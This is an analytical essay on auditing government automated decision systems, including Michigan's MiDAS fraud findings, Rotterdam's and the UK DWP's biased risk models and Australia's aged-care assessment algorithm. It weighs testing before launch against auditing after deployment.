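### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as a set of automated "logic trees". When employers' wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, lost by default.

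Many people had no chance to answer the questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that MiDAS sometimes failed to send it, or sent it to an online account that the person no longer used. Some recipients' benefits had ended years earlier, and the system had no other way to tell them about the questionnaire.

The agency also averaged wages over a quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through could seem to have hidden earnings while on benefit. Robodebt later did much the same over a year. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that penalties could reach four times the original sum.

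The agency later reviewed its own fraud findings in two batches. The first covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, and 20,965 of them (93%) turned out not to involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The second covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had taken some part. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals.

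The 93% figure therefore doesn't apply to all of MiDAS's findings. If the agency also reversed 47.5% of the remaining cases, the overall share was about 68%. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the agency gives that number for everyone with a fraud finding, right or wrong. A reversal doesn't always prove innocence, because the agency reversed averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were reluctant to do. Even so, an accusation of fraud that the agency can't support is a serious error, and human involvement clearly didn't prevent it.

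Appeal results had already provided evidence of the problem. FOX 17 reports that the state's auditor found judges upheld the agency in only 8% of misrepresentation cases. People who appeal aren't a random sample, so this figure alone couldn't establish the overall error rate, but it was good reason for the agency to stop and check its other decisions.

A feasible test before launch would almost certainly have caught the fault. The agency could have run MiDAS on old cases and asked employers for the weekly wages. If 93% of the computer's findings were wrong, checking two at random would have had a 99.5% chance of exposing at least one mistake. The unanswered questionnaires would have been harder to predict, because a tester who plays a claimant knows to log in. But the agency could have counted how many of the people on its list had used their accounts recently.

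Only later evidence could show the full harm MiDAS caused. Carr reports that people had wages seized, lost their homes and went bankrupt, and that some still fail credit checks. In January 2024, almost nine years after the lawsuit began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the fund that collected penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, so an agency that watched only its revenue would have thought MiDAS was a success.

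### Bias that nobody measured before the launch

Rotterdam used a risk score to choose welfare recipients for investigation from 2017 until 2021, when it stopped after outside criticism. The model scored about 30,000 people. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Journalists who obtained the model ran that test and published the results in 2023. They changed one characteristic of a person at a time and compared the scores. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise the score.

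Rotterdam could have made the same comparison before 2017, because it needs only the model and some profiles. The comparison wouldn't have shown whether the model wrongly flagged women more often, since that requires investigating people with both high and low scores, but it would have helped the city decide what to investigate. France's Cnaf also confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, although its random checks give it better data for such an audit than most agencies have.

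The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government and reports to parliament, looked at nine government algorithms in 2022. It checked who was responsible for each one, what data and model it used, and how the organisation protected privacy and controlled access. Six of the nine did not meet all the basic requirements. The police, for example, weren't checking for bias in a system that predicts where crimes will occur, although they had used it nationwide since 2017. The system scores small squares on a map, so the people affected are hard to count, but the police could have compared the flagged squares with neighbourhood population figures before the launch.

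In a wider survey in 2024, the Court of Audit found that government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of them appeared in the public algorithm register. Audits like this can cover many systems and show which ones nobody has assessed for risks. They don't measure how many decisions are wrong, so an algorithm with good documentation and a high error rate could still pass.

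In February 2024, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions compared outcomes from a fraud model it had used for well over a year. The model screened requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. The internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department concluded that using the model was still reasonable and proportionate, partly because staff make the final decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and The Guardian reported on it that December.

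The department had not analysed race, sex or religion. The released version also concealed which groups fared worse, and outsiders can't tell from it how many people the model affected. A benefits department knows claimants' ages and usually their nationalities before it builds a model, so the department could have compared at least those groups on a random sample before launch. It couldn't compare ethnic groups at any stage without knowing claimants' ethnicity.

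### Complaints about Australia's aged-care algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government-funded care older Australians can get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns one of eight funding levels. These range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The assessor can't change the result. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs support.

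Complaints were the first sign of trouble. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that a Senate inquiry had heard that 834 people had asked for an internal review. In many cases, people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were given less support. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* counts 989 requests, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* puts the total at more than 1,000.

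The government drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. In March the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, said that only 800 people had asked for a review after more than 180,000 assessments, according to HelloCare (2026). An official later told senators that the system had completed 212,549 assessments and that 0.5% of people had requested a review, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

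That percentage is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows what share of the people with a wrong result got it changed. By early June, according to Liao, the department had closed 606 requests and changed the result in 132 cases. If those 132 were half of all the people with a wrong result, there were 264 errors, or about 0.1% of assessments. If they were only one in 100, there were 13,200 errors, or about 6%.

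The success rate of reviews is just as easy to misread. The department changed 22% of the results it had finished reviewing, but that total includes 215 people who withdrew their requests and 102 who had no legal standing. Among the 224 requests where the department either upheld or changed the result, it changed 59%. The department might also have reviewed the easiest cases first. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reported an earlier count of 24 changes in 181 completed reviews, or 13%.

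Complaints are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating how common those faults are. After the tool repeatedly failed to rate motor neurone disease as urgent, the government announced in June a priority route for patients with the disease. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* describes another case, which was raised in the Senate. A man with very poor eyesight could find his own toilet from memory, so the algorithm counted him as mobile and continent and gave him level two. He couldn't see which medicines he was taking, and Senator David Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level four.

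Assessors can use free-text boxes to describe needs that don't fit the standard answers, but the algorithm doesn't use that text. One complaint can therefore alert an auditor to possible errors in the assessments of everyone with such needs.

### Whom do complaints miss?

People have to know that a decision may be wrong before they can complain about it. Older Australians often don't know the reasoning behind their scores, and they may find an appeal cumbersome and stressful, as the Hindustan Times article points out. The man with poor eyesight had a daughter who moved in with him, and a senator told his story. Someone with dementia and no close family could receive the same wrong result without anyone noticing.

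Complaints also rarely reveal errors in the claimant's favour. If the algorithm gives some people too much funding and others too little, reviews will mostly show the second problem. Complaints also miss people who die before making one. More than 6,400 older Australians died while waiting for home-support funding, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This figure isn't evidence that the algorithm ranked them wrongly, but if it did, review requests may not reveal it.

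A random audit could sample from all these people. Experienced clinicians could assess 1,000 randomly chosen applicants without seeing the algorithm's results. If they disagreed with 5% of those results, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. A complex assessment can take up to three hours, so the audit would take at most about 3,000 hours. Its 1,000 assessments would be few compared with the 40,000 a month that officials reported.

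The department could have done this before November 2025, but it tested other things instead. In a small 2022 trial, actors played older people and assessors could still override the result. The department also cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, objected that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

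Rintoul reports that an outside organisation examined the data behind the algorithm, but that no outside expert audited its actual results. The department's secretary, Blair Comley, told senators it was difficult to tell whether the final version was "97 per cent the same" as the one tested. Comparing the two versions on the 200,000 existing assessments would have answered that question.

### What the Ombudsman could and couldn't establish

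Anderson's office began with the complaints. In April 2026, it was not investigating the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). On 26 October, almost a year after the launch, Anderson reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably. By then, the system would have been used to assess about 400,000 people if assessments had continued at 40,000 a month.

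He found problems that no test of the software's calculations could have revealed. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had not understood important parts of the law it had drawn up for the tool, and perhaps still didn't. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* (2026) adds that he criticised the checks on assessors' qualifications and said the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

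But Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people got a wrong one. So after a year of use, hundreds of reviews and a formal investigation, the tool's failure rate was still unknown. The government has promised an independent review for the first half of 2027.

### What limits an audit?

Auditors can't examine a system they don't know about. Australia's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, iTnews reports. Even when an algorithm is published, auditors may not have enough to test it. The health department published information about its classification rules on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. They would also need real assessments,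 which contain medical details.

Even with full access, auditors may not know which decisions were correct. Michigan's reviews covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, so they could not show what fraud it had missed (the selective-labels problem). Old cases are harder to check because employers close, witnesses forget and claimants throw away their payslips.

The auditor may also depend on the organisation under audit. Michigan's agency reviewed its own fraud findings, though in 2016 it worked with the US Department of Labor. The British department analysed the fairness of its own model and decided what to release. Australia's government has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the aged-care algorithms. Whoever does that work should be able to publish the results without the department's approval, because a finding that many people need more support would be expensive for the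 government. But internal auditors know the data and can start sooner, so it may be best for them to do the routine checks and for an outsider to repeat a random selection of them.

An auditor may find a serious fault but be unable to stop the system. Anderson recommended a law that would let assessors replace a clinically inappropriate result. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports that Rae accepted that the system was not always right but rejected a broad human override. The government plans a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. A Senate committee has also called for an override, and the Senate has passed a bill to create one, but the lower house had not passed it as of July.

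An unelected auditor with the power to switch off a public service could leave thousands of people with no decision at all. The system that the tool replaced may also have been worse in some ways. Officials say that under Australia's old assessment system, people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them, and Rae says waiting times have since fallen from as much as 10 months to less than one. A more limited power would avoid leaving people without decisions. If an audit found more errors than a published limit allowed, the agency would have to stop making refusals and reductions automatically, while approvals continued.

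The Australian government has asked its Attorney-General to develop rules for automated decisions across federal agencies. In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill, which Parliament has not passed. It would require risk assessments and explanations, and would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

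### How the six checks compare

| Check | What it observes | What it assumes | What it misses | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Outputs on constructed cases | The cases resemble real ones, and the expected answers are right | Circumstances that nobody thought to include | Nobody |
| Proof | The code, for every input in its scope | The condition states the law correctly, and the agency runs the proven program | Wrong input data, and letters that never arrive | Nobody |
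| Replay | Outputs on past files | The recorded outcomes are right and still relevant | Errors among people whom nobody investigated | Nobody, apart from the loss of privacy |
| Shadow run | Outputs on live cases | Someone establishes the right answers independently | How officials and claimants respond to the output | Nobody through the system |
| Pilot | Decisions and reactions in a limited group | The participants and staff resemble those elsewhere | Rare errors and small gaps between groups | People in the pilot |
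| Audit | Decisions and their consequences across the caseload | The records are complete, and reviewers can find the truth | People who gave up before getting a decision | Everyone wronged before the agency acts |

The gaps in these methods only partly overlap. For example, an audit usefully complements a proof because it can check the factual assumptions behind the proof. Replay and simulation often share a weakness because the people who design simulated cases tend to learn what is normal from past files.

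### Do early checks give bad systems false legitimacy?

Critics of testing before deployment worry that a reassuring certificate may be worse than none because of how agencies use it. A department can cite a certificate in Parliament or in court as if it proved the system fair, even if the certificate covers only a narrow technical question. Officials may then dismiss complaints because the system has "passed". Testing can also make a system's purpose seem settled, which was one objection to Amsterdam's welfare model.

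Australia's aged-care tool lends some support to this argument. Officials repeatedly defended it by citing more than 200,000 assessments, although these were done before the final version. Anyone hearing that number could easily assume that someone had checked 200,000 results against the right answers.

But the argument also applies to evidence from a system's use. Rae defended the same tool with a low rate of review requests, and Michigan's growing penalty fund could have been mistaken for proof that MiDAS was catching criminals. Any number can lend false legitimacy if officials don't say what it measures. Refusing to test wouldn't remove the problem either, because governments are willing to launch systems without a certificate, as they did with Robodebt.

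Critics can also check a claim if it is specific. Anderson could object to the department's evidence because he could compare the versions it had tested with the one in use. Agencies should therefore publish the tested version, the failures and the untested groups along with the result. That shouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the system's purpose, since a test of accuracy can't answer that objection.

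### Does relying on audit turn citizens into test subjects?

The opposite objection is that an agency relying on audits alone is experimenting on the public. People in medical research normally consent and can leave the trial, but an unemployed person in Michigan could do neither, and didn't know that the fraud finding came from an unproven method. The harm also falls on people who have little money to absorb it, while the knowledge benefits the agency and later claimants. Refunds don't fully repair the harm, because some families lost their homes.

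Defenders of early deployment can reply that the officials who now decide claims have not been tested either. Suppose officials wrongly decide 3% of housing-benefit claims and the software would get only 1% wrong. Each month of further testing would then leave about 1,700 more people with a wrong decision. Some faults also appear only in real use, so the agency must eventually use the software on real claimants to find them.

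This reply is strong when the agency has measured both error rates. Otherwise, the agency can't know that the software is better, and a delay might protect people from a worse process. Measuring usually takes little time compared with the life of the system. Michigan's agency could have checked 100 of MiDAS's findings against weekly wages in a few weeks, but the false accusations continued for 22 months.

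The reply also doesn't justify launching everywhere at once. If the agency has already run the tests that put nobody at risk, it can start by using the software on 1% of claims. At a 1% failure rate, about eight people would get a wrong decision in the first month instead of 830. Auditors could check all of the roughly 830 decisions made that month for little more than the cost of checking the usual 500.
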